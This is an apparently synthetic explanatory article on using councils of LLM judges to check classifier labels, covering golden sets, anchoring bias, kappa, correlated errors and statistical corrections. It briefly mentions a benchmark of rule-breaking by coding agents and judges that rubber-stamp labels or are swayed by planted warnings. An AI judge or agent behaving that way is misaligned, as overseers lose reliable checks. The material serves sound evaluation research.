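# Councils of LLM judges as validators of classifier outputs, and their relation to reinforcement learning from AI feedback

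## Classifiers, golden sets and councils of LLM judges

A classifier assigns each item one of a fixed set of labels. Examples include spam filters and systems that mark website comments as "toxic" or "not toxic". Whoever runs a classifier needs to know how often it is wrong. Traditionally, people label a sample of the same items and count how often the classifier's labels differ from theirs, but careful human labelling is slow and expensive. Since about 2023, many teams have therefore used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do the checking.

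An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to assess whether an output is correct or how good it is. A council, also called a panel, jury or ensemble, combines the verdicts of several LLM judges into one. Because the judges make mistakes, careful teams check them against a golden set, a small collection of items labeled by trusted human experts. These labels count as correct, even though experts sometimes disagree.

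### Two comparisons

Suppose that a toxicity classifier has labelled 10,000 comments, and experts have labelled a random 200 of them as a golden set. Three LLM instances, each a separate call to a model with no view of the other calls, then check all 10,000 of the classifier's labels and decide by majority vote. This council accepts 8,900 labels and rejects 1,100. Its 89% acceptance rate may differ from the classifier's accuracy, because the council can also make mistakes.

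That conclusion conflates a test of the council, which checks its verdicts against the golden set on the 200 comments, and a test of the classifier, which checks its labels against the council's verdicts on all 10,000. The second test is reliable only to the extent that the council proved accurate in the first. For example, the classifier might be right on 9,000 comments, and the council might accept 8,700 of those labels along with 200 of the 1,000 wrong ones, for a total of 8,900. A worse classifier, right on only 8,000 comments, would get the same total from a laxer council that accepted 7,760 of the right labels and 1,140 of the 2,000 wrong ones, despite making twice as many errors. Distinguishing the two cases requires items whose correct labels are known, because the council's verdicts alone are not enough.

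Researchers can also use the golden set to estimate the classifier's accuracy directly, without a council. If the classifier is wrong on 20 of the 200 comments, its error rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. A council might narrow that range, and it can flag suspect labels among the 9,800 comments that no expert has read.

Many researchers use LLM judges without checking them against human judgment. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it this way. A medical study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), did make the comparison. Its expert panels could not score every diagnosis that ten models produced, so a jury of three LLMs scored them all, and the researchers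 compared the jury's scores with 300 of the panels' scores. Agreement was generally good, but the jury was consistently stricter than the experts. Without the panels' scores, that strictness would have looked like poor performance by the models being tested.

### Ways to build a council

The simplest council is one model called several times. Its members differ only because an LLM generates text with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Repeated calls can average out these random errors, but not a mistake that the model makes every time, such as reading a reclaimed slur as an insult.

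A team can also give one model several prompts, such as one with a bare definition of toxicity, one with worked examples and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. This makes the judgments vary more than chance alone does, though each prompt adds its own bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested how the examples in a prompt affect a model that judges answers to questions about videos. With examples skewed toward acceptance, the judge accepted 82% of the answers on one dataset, about 27 percentage points more than with comparable unskewed sets. An equal skew toward rejection had no such effect. If three prompts in a council shared the same lenient examples, all three judgments would therefore be lenient.

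A more ambitious design uses different models, in the hope that companies with different training data produce models with different blind spots. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) has nine members from seven model families. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity experiment gives a reason to try this. They had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7 and ran ten models under twelve combinations of prompt and rating scale. Six different models came first in at least one combination, so a team could not simply pick the best judge. Averaging three judges built on different models cut the average deviation from the human ratings by 35%. However, an LLM had written the sentences, and the researchers had removed the most toxic ones to protect the raters, so real comments may be harder to rate. Averaging ratings on a scale is also more forgiving than voting on a label, where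 a small error can change a judge's vote.

In all these designs the judges work separately and a simple rule, usually majority vote, combines their verdicts. Other councils let their members read one another's answers. The best-known, which made "council" a common word for such groups, is llm-council, a small web app that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted on GitHub in November 2025. A user puts a question to a group of models instead of a single favourite, according to Karpathy's description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025). In the default set-up, as VentureBeat described it, four models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI first answer separately. Each then ranks the others' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Finally, a "chairman" model reads the answers and rankings and writes a single reply.

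Karpathy wrote the app to help him read books. The models consistently praised GPT-5.1's answers most, but he found them too wordy and preferred Gemini's. Although this is one reader's taste, it shows that a council can favor answers its user likes less.

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) adapted Karpathy's code for medical cases. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced a feature called Council, in which two models write separate reports and a third summarises where they agree and differ. Both of these councils write answers. A chairman has less to contribute to a council that checks a classifier, because that council only has to return a verdict.

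A drawback of discussion is that a judge that reads the others' verdicts may simply follow them. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to agree on a decision. The evidence shared by all four pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in just 17–36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. One model, Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85% of runs. Judges of a toxic comment all read the same comment, so they have no private facts to lose this way, but a lone judge who has spotted the problem may still give way to the other two. The three instances in the running example therefore vote without conferring.

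### Blind relabelling and review

A team must also decide what to show the judges. In blind relabelling, a judge sees the comment and the label definitions and chooses a label, which a program then compares with the classifier's. In review, the judge also sees the classifier's label and decides whether it is right. Review has an advantage when several labels are defensible, because the judge can accept a reasonable label that it would not have picked. However, seeing the classifier's label may sway the judge.

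In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured that influence on the outputs of a real classifier. The classifier labelled messages from marketing campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and it was right on about half of the 441 messages that had human labels. The researchers first gave GPT-4.1 the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. GPT-4.1 found the correct label for 22% of them when it didn't see the classifier's label, and for 11% when the prompt included that label as the result of an earlier attempt.

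They then took the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and planted a wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly without seeing a label, and it switched to the planted label on 17 of them. An instruction to ignore earlier results reduced such switches to 7 out of 163. The experiment covers one model and one company's data, and the prompts presented the label as leftover information from a previous round, whereas a real review would ask about the label directly. Even so, the setup is similar to pasting a classifier's output into a judge's prompt.

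Direct review also has problems. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied systems that decide whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. Three LLMs scored how well the evidence supported each decision. The probability that a correct decision outscored a wrong one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, depending on the dataset, the model and the prompt. Guessing would give 0.5, so some judges systematically preferred the wrong decisions. When the researchers hid the decision and asked the same models to match the records themselves, the equivalent figure reached 0.98 to 1.00 on records with distinctive names and 0.93 to 0.95 on medical terms. Matching records and grading a decision are different tasks, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but they do show that the models had the knowledge to judge well and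 often failed to use it when they could see a label. Ravideshik and Kejriwal write that such a judge "may validate rather than evaluate".

Letting the judge check the facts may not fix this. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false warning from a supposed expert, and it marked the run as failed.

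Experts who build a golden set should likewise see neither the classifier's labels nor the council's. For *Poli-Bias* (2026), annotators marked whether they agreed with scores that an earlier LLM judge had given. Labels made this way inflate the agreement of any judge that resembles the earlier one, so the researchers used them only to tune and select judges and ran a separate blind study.

### Scoring the council on the golden set

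A confusion matrix is a table that counts each combination of verdict and truth. In the running example, where the classifier is right on 180 of the 200 golden comments, the council's matrix might look like this:

| | Council accepts | Council rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 174 | 6 | 180 |
| Classifier wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct classifier outputs that the council accepts, here 174 out of 180, or 97%. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. A council that accepted everything would score 100% on both, so neither rate is useful without the other. The difference between them was small for Kapetanovic and colleagues' blind GPT-4.1, which agreed with 76% of the classifier's correct labels and 66% of its wrong ones. The judge couldn't copy the classifier's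 mistakes because the label was hidden, but it made most of the same mistakes on its own.

Overall accuracy can conceal these differences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had judges mark answers to difficult exam questions, giving them the verified answers. All 60 judge designs were between 93% and 98% accurate, though these figures are somewhat inflated because the labels counted as correct came partly from the judges' own consensus. On the items where nearly all the designs agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance and every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection. In a council checking a classifier, wrong acceptances would let the classifier's mistakes through, while wrong rejections would flag correct outputs as mistakes.

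A single false-acceptance rate can also hide differences between types of error. Suppose 4 of the classifier's 20 errors are toxic comments it missed, and the other 16 are harmless comments it flagged. If the council accepts 3 of the 4 missed comments and only 1 of the 16 false alarms, its overall rate is still 20%, but it lets through most of the errors that a moderation team worries about most. Four comments are far too few to estimate a rate from, a common difficulty when the important class is rare.

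Rare classes distort agreement figures too. Here are the council's own labels, from blind relabelling, against the experts' labels for the same 200 comments:

| | Council: toxic | Council: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: toxic | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Experts: not toxic | 3 | 187 | 190 |
| Total | 6 | 194 | 200 |

Council and experts agree on 190 comments out of 200, or 95%. But the council found only 3 of the 10 toxic comments, and a program that called every comment "not toxic" would also have scored 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

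kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts label 5% of the comments toxic, and the council labels 3% toxic. By chance, both would label 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015 of the comments "toxic" and 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215 "not toxic", for a total chance agreement of 0.923. With an observed agreement of 0.95, kappa is (0.95 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The program that never labels a comment "toxic" has a kappa of exactly 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, defines a reliable judge as one with more than 80% agreement and a kappa above 0.6. The council easily meets the agreement threshold, but its kappa is well below 0.6.

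The same pattern appears in real data. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared failures in commercial recommendations by OpenAI and Anthropic models and found 95.1% agreement on the stage at which they failed. But about 96% or more of each company's failures fell into the first stage, so chance agreement was 93.0% and kappa was only 0.29.

Kappa also has a drawback, because it changes with the mix of labels. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes but had a kappa of only 0.18, because nearly all the eyes fell into one category. Rebalancing the agreed cases between the two categories, without changing their total number, raised kappa to 0.77. A team should therefore not compare kappas from golden sets with different shares of toxic comments. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree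 Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected measures for this reason.

A low kappa can reflect a real failure by the judge rather than an artefact. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation and about zero on two types that agents rarely committed. The paper attributes such scores largely to the rarity of the violations. Rarity can lower kappa, but a judge that never spotted a rare violation would also score about zero. A team needs the full confusion matrix to distinguish the two cases.

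### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far judges agree with each other, or with themselves when they repeat a task. Validity is how far a verdict matches what it is meant to measure, here the correct label. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, illustrate the difference with a thermometer stuck on one reading, which is perfectly consistent but measures nothing. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At one setting, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that didn't affect the correct answer, but changed it after only 32% of the edits that did. One could test the toxicity council the same way by correcting a typo in "you are not an idiot", which should leave the verdict unchanged, and then deleting the "not", which should change it.

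High reliability can even come from a bias, as it would in a judge that always chose the first of two answers. Norman and colleagues examined LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 for consistency with themselves while clearly favouring answers in one position.

Agreement between different models doesn't guarantee that they are right either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three human annotators scored legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with each other much more than the humans did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several raters), yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average. The low agreement among the humans probably explains some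 of the weak correlation, but the judges' agreement must have had some source other than the human view of quality. Likewise, when all three instances in the running example accept a label, their unanimity is evidence of reliability, and the golden set is needed to measure how often unanimous verdicts are correct.

Developers also use LLM judges to train models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), rewards are based on an AI model's judgments, whereas the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on human preferences. Wrongly accepting an output makes an estimate less accurate in validation, but in training it rewards the model's mistake, so it matters whether a council would provide better rewards than a single judge.

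## Voting theory: what extra judges add when their errors overlap

A council of three judges costs three times as much as one judge. Whether it is also right more often depends on how accurate the judges are and how often they make the same mistakes. Voting theory covers both, and most of it needs only simple arithmetic.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that voters are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under these conditions, adding two voters to an odd-sized group makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

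If three toxicity judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, because any of the three could be the one that errs. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%. For five judges, the cases with five, four and three correct votes add up to 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 ≈ 94.2%.

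The improvement comes from cases where the first three judges split two to one, because only then can two new judges change the result. The new judges correct a wrong majority when both are right (probability 0.64) and overturn a right one when both are wrong (0.04). Corrections are therefore more common than new errors, even though fewer of the split votes start with a wrong majority.

If p is below one half, extra voters make the group less accurate. Because toxic comments are rare, judges can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of them. If each judge recognises only 40% of toxic comments, a majority of three finds 35% of them, and a majority of five finds 32%. A team should therefore check the first condition separately for each label.

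The second condition is harder to meet. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) invokes Condorcet's theorem for a vote among three set-ups of one AI model, which classified speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The set-ups differed in the examples and context they gave the model. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and their majority vote reached 87.7%, which the paper describes as consistent with weakly correlated errors. But three independent voters with those accuracies would have reached about 94%, nearly eight percentage points above the best set-up. The vote gained only one point, so the correlation can't have been very weak.

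### When judges share a verdict

To model shared mistakes, suppose that on 40% of comments something leads all three judges to the same verdict, such as a misleading phrase or a gap in the definition of toxicity they were all given. That shared verdict is right 80% of the time. On the other 60% of comments, they judge independently, as before. Each judge on its own is still 80% accurate.

When the judges share a verdict, the majority is no more accurate than one judge. The majority's overall accuracy is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.896 ≈ 85.8%, compared with 89.6% for independent judges. The council loses about 40% of the improvement over a single judge that independent judges would have brought.

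Unanimous verdicts suffer more. Three independent judges are all right on 51.2% of comments and all wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. They are thus unanimous on 52%, and the error rate among those is 0.8 / 52, or 1.5%. In the shared-verdict model, the corresponding figures are:

- all three right: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.512 = 62.7%
- all three wrong: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.008 = 8.5%

The judges are now unanimous on 71.2% of comments, and 8.5 / 71.2 = 11.9% of these verdicts are wrong. Unanimous verdicts have become more common and much less reliable. A team that sent only split votes to a human would miss all of these errors.

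Real panels show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges labeled how one sentence relates to another, and the majority label of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On one dataset, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

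Errors may cluster because some items are hard, even if the judges have nothing else in common. The study tested this by simulating independent votes, giving each judge its real error rates on easy, medium and hard items. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, while the real majority was right 72% of the time. Allowing for difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. However, the study measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, so an item that is easy for people but hard for LLMs would count as easy.

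Shared mistakes may also be hard to avoid without making the judges worse. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' independence is in fundamental tension with their competence. In a toxicity council, for example, putting the same careful definition in every prompt should make each judge more accurate, but where the definition is wrong, it misleads them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible because they think it rests on unjustified premises. The shared-verdict model fits that view. Its accuracy rises with each pair of new judges but can never exceed 92%, because the shared verdicts are wrong on 8% of all comments.

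*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) studies another form of dependence, extending Condorcet's theorem to voters who differ in competence and partly follow an opinion leader. In a council, a shared prompt or common training data can have a similar influence, even if no judge reads another's answer.

### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have long faced a similar problem. Interviewing five members of one household tells a pollster less than interviewing five strangers, because relatives tend to give similar answers. Leslie Kish's formula from the 1960s converts such a sample into the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. For a council it reads:

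effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is their mean error correlation. To calculate r, a team marks each judge right or wrong on every golden item, correlates these marks for each pair of judges, and averages the results. The formula gives k votes if r is 0 and one vote if r is 1.

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each judge errs with probability e, the share of k independent judges that are wrong on an item has a variance of e(1 − e)/k. A correlation of r between the judges' errors multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)r, as *SLMJury* (2026) explains in a study of small models as judges. Dividing k by that factor gives the number of independent judges that would have the same variance.

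In the shared-verdict model, r is exactly 0.4 because two judges' errors coincide on 40% of comments and are unrelated on the rest. This is realistic, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured 0.39 on one dataset. The table shows the effect of adding judges to such a council.

| Judges | Majority accuracy if independent | Majority accuracy with 40% shared verdicts | Effective votes at r = 0.4 |
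|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 85.8% | 1.67 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 88.5% | 1.92 |
| 9 | 98.0% | 90.8% | 2.14 |
| No limit | 100% | 92.0% | 2.50 |

As k grows, the denominator approaches k × r, so the values in the last column approach a ceiling of 1/r, or 2.5 votes when r is 0.4. Halving the correlation to 0.2 would raise the ceiling to 5. Three judges with r = 0.2 provide 2.14 effective votes, as many as nine judges with r = 0.4. A team with money for more judges may therefore gain more by looking for judges whose errors are less correlated.

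Yet r alone doesn't determine how accurate the majority is. Two councils of three judges can differ widely even if every judge is 80% accurate and r = 0.4 for every pair. In the first council, whenever two judges are wrong, the third is wrong too. All three are wrong on 10.4% of comments and exactly one is wrong on another 28.8%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time, the same as if the judges were independent. In the second, exactly two judges are wrong on 28.8% of comments and all three on 0.8%, so the majority is right only 70.4% of the time, which is worse than any single judge. The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but a team that has a golden set should also count how often the majority is right.

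### When the council repeats the classifier's mistakes

The classifier is effectively one more voter, and its errors can overlap with the council's. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of comments and the council on 90%. With only two labels, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 74% of comments (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If instead the council errs only on comments the classifier also gets wrong, both are right on 80% of comments and both are wrong on 10%, so they agree on 90%.

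The classifier's accuracy is 80% in both cases, so the independent council's figure understates it and the overlapping council's figure overstates it. The independent council has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-acceptance rate of 10%, compared with 100% and 50% for the overlapping council.

Out of 10,000 comments, the classifier mislabels 2,000. The independent council finds 1,800 of these mistakes, while the overlapping council finds only 1,000. In everyday use, the overlapping council might still seem better, because all 1,000 of its flags are correct, whereas 800 of the independent council's 2,600 flags are false alarms. Reviewing the flagged comments would not reveal the missed mistakes, because they are among the comments that the council accepted.

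Overlap is most likely when the classifier is itself an LLM. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models, a setup that resembles blind relabelling. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as an error. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors against correct labels separately for each model it evaluates. A false-acceptance rate measured on an old classifier may therefore not hold for its replacement.

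A classifier can also inherit an LLM's mistakes through its training labels. Many teams train a small classifier on labels from a large model, and if the council includes that model, it will be judging outputs learned from its own labels. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a related bias in LLM judges, which favoured models trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. Two models counted as related if one was derived from the other or both belonged to the same family. The experiments tested preferences between written answers, so they don't show how large the effect is for classifier labels, but the same mechanism could operate there.

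Replacing the LLMs with another kind of judge may not be enough to avoid the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. The paper lists several possible reasons that it could not separate, including shared training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions among the human raters. As the last reason suggests, the golden set can create apparent overlap too. If an expert label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right will seem to have made the same mistake.

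### Majority, unanimity and weights

Majority vote gives the judges equal weight and treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as equally bad. If wrong acceptances are worse, a team can require unanimity before it accepts a label. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong labels, moving from majority vote to unanimity cuts the share of wrong labels accepted from 10.4% to 0.8%, but it also cuts the share of correct labels accepted from 89.6% to 51.2%. Unanimity is much less effective at keeping out wrong labels when the judges share mistakes. If they return a shared verdict on 40% of labels and judge the rest independently, unanimity cuts the share of wrong labels accepted only from 14.2% to 8.5%, and the share of correct labels accepted still falls from 85.8% to 62.7%.

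The city council recordings show this trade-off. When two set-ups had to agree that a speaker was a member of the public, 93% of the speakers they identified were. A different pair, for which identification by either set-up was enough, found 85% of all the members of the public. The majority vote best balanced avoiding wrong identifications with finding as many members of the public as possible.

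When judges differ in accuracy, a council can give the better ones more weight. For independent judges and two equally common labels, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right, log(p / (1 − p)). A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41. In a council with one 90% judge and two 60% judges, the strong judge should always prevail, because the other two together weigh only 0.81. A simple majority would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong judge alone. If the other two were 80% accurate, they would weigh 1.39 each and could together outvote the strong judge, and a simple majority would be right 93% of the time.

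Setting these weights requires an estimate of each judge's accuracy. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, suggest using a voter's track record or, failing that, the voters' ratings of one another. An LLM judge's track record is its results on the golden set. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) varies the weights from item to item. Its system trains models to predict how reliable each judge will be on a particular text, then averages the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable, giving more weight to those with higher predictions.

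### Estimating reliability without labels

Researchers can sometimes estimate how accurate the judges are without any expert labels. The classic method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, starts from provisional answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each judge's confusion matrix against those answers, uses the matrices to recalculate each label's probability for each item, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

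A small example shows how raters' accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree. Suppose judge A agrees with the classifier on 74% of comments and with judge B on 66%, and judge B agrees with the classifier on 62%. Define a rater's advantage over guessing as 2p − 1, where p is its accuracy. If two raters err independently and each is as accurate on one label as on the other, then twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their advantages. The three products here are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of judge A's advantage is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If all three raters do better than guessing, judge A's advantage is 0.8, which makes judge A 90% accurate, the classifier 80% and judge B 70%.

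The calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one rater's error doesn't change the probability of another's. Suppose the classifier and both judges are each 80% accurate, but all three share a single verdict on 40% of comments and reach independent verdicts on the rest. Each pair then agrees on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 80.8% of comments. The same equations give every rater an advantage of √0.616, or 0.785, and hence an estimated accuracy of 89%, which is too high because they treat the extra agreement from shared verdicts as evidence of accuracy.

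Experiments with LLMs give mixed results. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (*A Jury, Not an Electorate*, 2026) applied a simplified Dawid-Skene model to nine small LLMs that answered 1,560 questions. With one answer per model, majority vote was right 63.0% of the time. Weighting the votes without using labels raised accuracy to 72.3%, close to the 73.0% from weights based on the correct answers, but the best single model reached 75.0%. The label-free method overtook it, at 76.9%, when the researchers sampled eight answers per model and used how often each answer appeared.

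By contrast, on one dataset in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Dawid-Skene estimation scored 70.7%, below the 72.0% of plain majority vote. Weighting likely had less room to improve on majority vote there because the nine judges' error rates all lay between 28% and 36%, while Rozza and colleagues' pool mixed strong and weak models.

Even where its weights worked, Rozza and colleagues' method was overconfident. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1%, but only 76.9% were right. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the method treated that agreement as evidence that the answers were right. Label-free weights may therefore help a team choose a label without providing a reliable estimate of how often that label will be wrong.

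Another label-free approach compares items with each other. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked eight LLMs which of two texts was better and fitted a statistical model in which every text has a quality score. The more two texts differ in quality, the more confidently a judge should prefer the better one. The model also estimates how sharply each judge's preferences respond to those differences, and gives less weight to judges whose preferences are vague or contradictory. On a set of news summaries, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 49.4 to 50.5 on a scale of 100.

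A judge's estimated reliability correlated at 0.72 with its agreement with humans, but at 0.90 with its internal consistency, measured by how rarely it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The method thus mainly measures consistency, which is only a partial guide to validity. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without correct labels, no method of this kind can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. To use the method on toxic comments, a team would also have to ask judges which of two comments is more toxic rather than ask for a label.

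*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to model the judges' shared mistakes directly. It assumes that scores reflect both an item's true quality and confounders, which are other features, such as length or style, that sway several judges at once. The method uses the way scores vary together to separate links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many of them. The method then has to identify which hidden factor is quality. One version picks the factor behind the strongest shared variation.

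That choice is an assumption about the judges. If swear words influenced a toxicity council more than hostility did, the method could mistake swearing for toxicity. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items as a safeguard when the assumption is doubtful.

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, majority vote among the LLM judges was 69.1% accurate, Dawid-Skene 73.5%, and the two versions of CARE 77.8% and 74.9%. The first version of CARE fell below majority vote on three of the five other classification and preference datasets, once by eight percentage points. The second beat majority vote on all six datasets. Dawid-Skene trailed majority vote by 15 points on two datasets about the safety and quality of chatbot answers. A team would therefore need some correct labels to tell which label-free method to trust.

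### Protection against a broken judge

Some judges fail in ways that have little to do with the item. An LLM may refuse to discuss an offensive comment, or return text that the surrounding program can't read and records as a score of zero. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found that such unreadable outputs were rare on average but reached 33% for the smallest judge on one set of multilingual prompts.

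They prove that a single corrupted judge can distort an average score without limit, however many other judges there are. If two judges give an answer 8 out of 10 and a third records a zero by mistake, the average is 5.3. They replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. For a single score this is the ordinary median, here 8, and it withstands corruption as long as fewer than half of the judges are affected. The distortion is unlimited only if scores can take any value. The largest gains in the experiments came from corrupted scores far outside the permitted scale, which a simple range check would also catch. For one type of corruption within the scale, the improvement was about 19%.

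The warning applies to averaged scores. In a yes/no vote, one corrupted judge changes only one vote, and Acharya and colleagues note that a majority vote fails only when at least half the judges are corrupted. One vote can still matter in a council of three. If one judge accepts everything and the other two are independent and 80% accurate, the council accepts a wrong label whenever either of those two does. That happens for 36% of wrong labels (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), compared with 10.4% with three working judges. A confusion matrix for each judge would reveal the fault, because it would show that this judge accepted all 20 of the classifier's mistakes in the golden set.

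## Statistical theory: correcting a council's verdicts with a golden set

Besides exposing a broken judge, a golden set lets a team estimate the classifier's accuracy from the council's acceptance rate. The team first uses the golden set to measure how often the council accepts correct labels and how often it accepts wrong ones. The calculation uses only the council's combined verdict, so it remains valid when the judges make the same mistakes.

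### The correction formula

Call the classifier's true accuracy θ, the council's sensitivity s and its false-acceptance rate a. The council accepts a share s of the correct labels and a share a of the wrong ones, so the total share it accepts, q, is:

q = sθ + a(1 − θ)

Rearranging gives the accuracy:

θ = (q − a) / (s − a)

Suppose a council accepts 80% of a classifier's labels, and on the golden set it accepts 95% of correct labels and 45% of wrong ones. The classifier's accuracy is then (0.80 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 70%, rather than 80%. Out of 10,000 labels at that accuracy, the council accepts 6,650 of the 7,000 correct ones and 1,350 of the 3,000 wrong ones, for a total of 8,000, or 80%.

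Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening, where the share of positive results differs from the share of people who are ill because the test misses some patients and flags some healthy people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. It shows that the raw acceptance rate is too high for classifiers whose true accuracy is below a / (a + 1 − s) and too low for those above it.

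For the council above, the crossover is 0.45 / 0.50, so its acceptance rate overstates the accuracy of every classifier that is less than 90% accurate. The council in the running example accepts 97% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones, which gives a crossover of 86%. The toxicity classifier is above that point, so the council's 89% acceptance rate slightly understates the classifier's accuracy, which the formula estimates at 90%.

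### How uncertain the corrected figure is

A team estimates s and a from a limited number of golden items, and errors in these estimates carry over into the result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximation for its square:

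(standard error)² ≈ [ q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/n₀ ] / (s − a)²

Here M is the number of council verdicts, n₁ the number of golden items the classifier labelled correctly, and n₀ the number it labelled wrongly.

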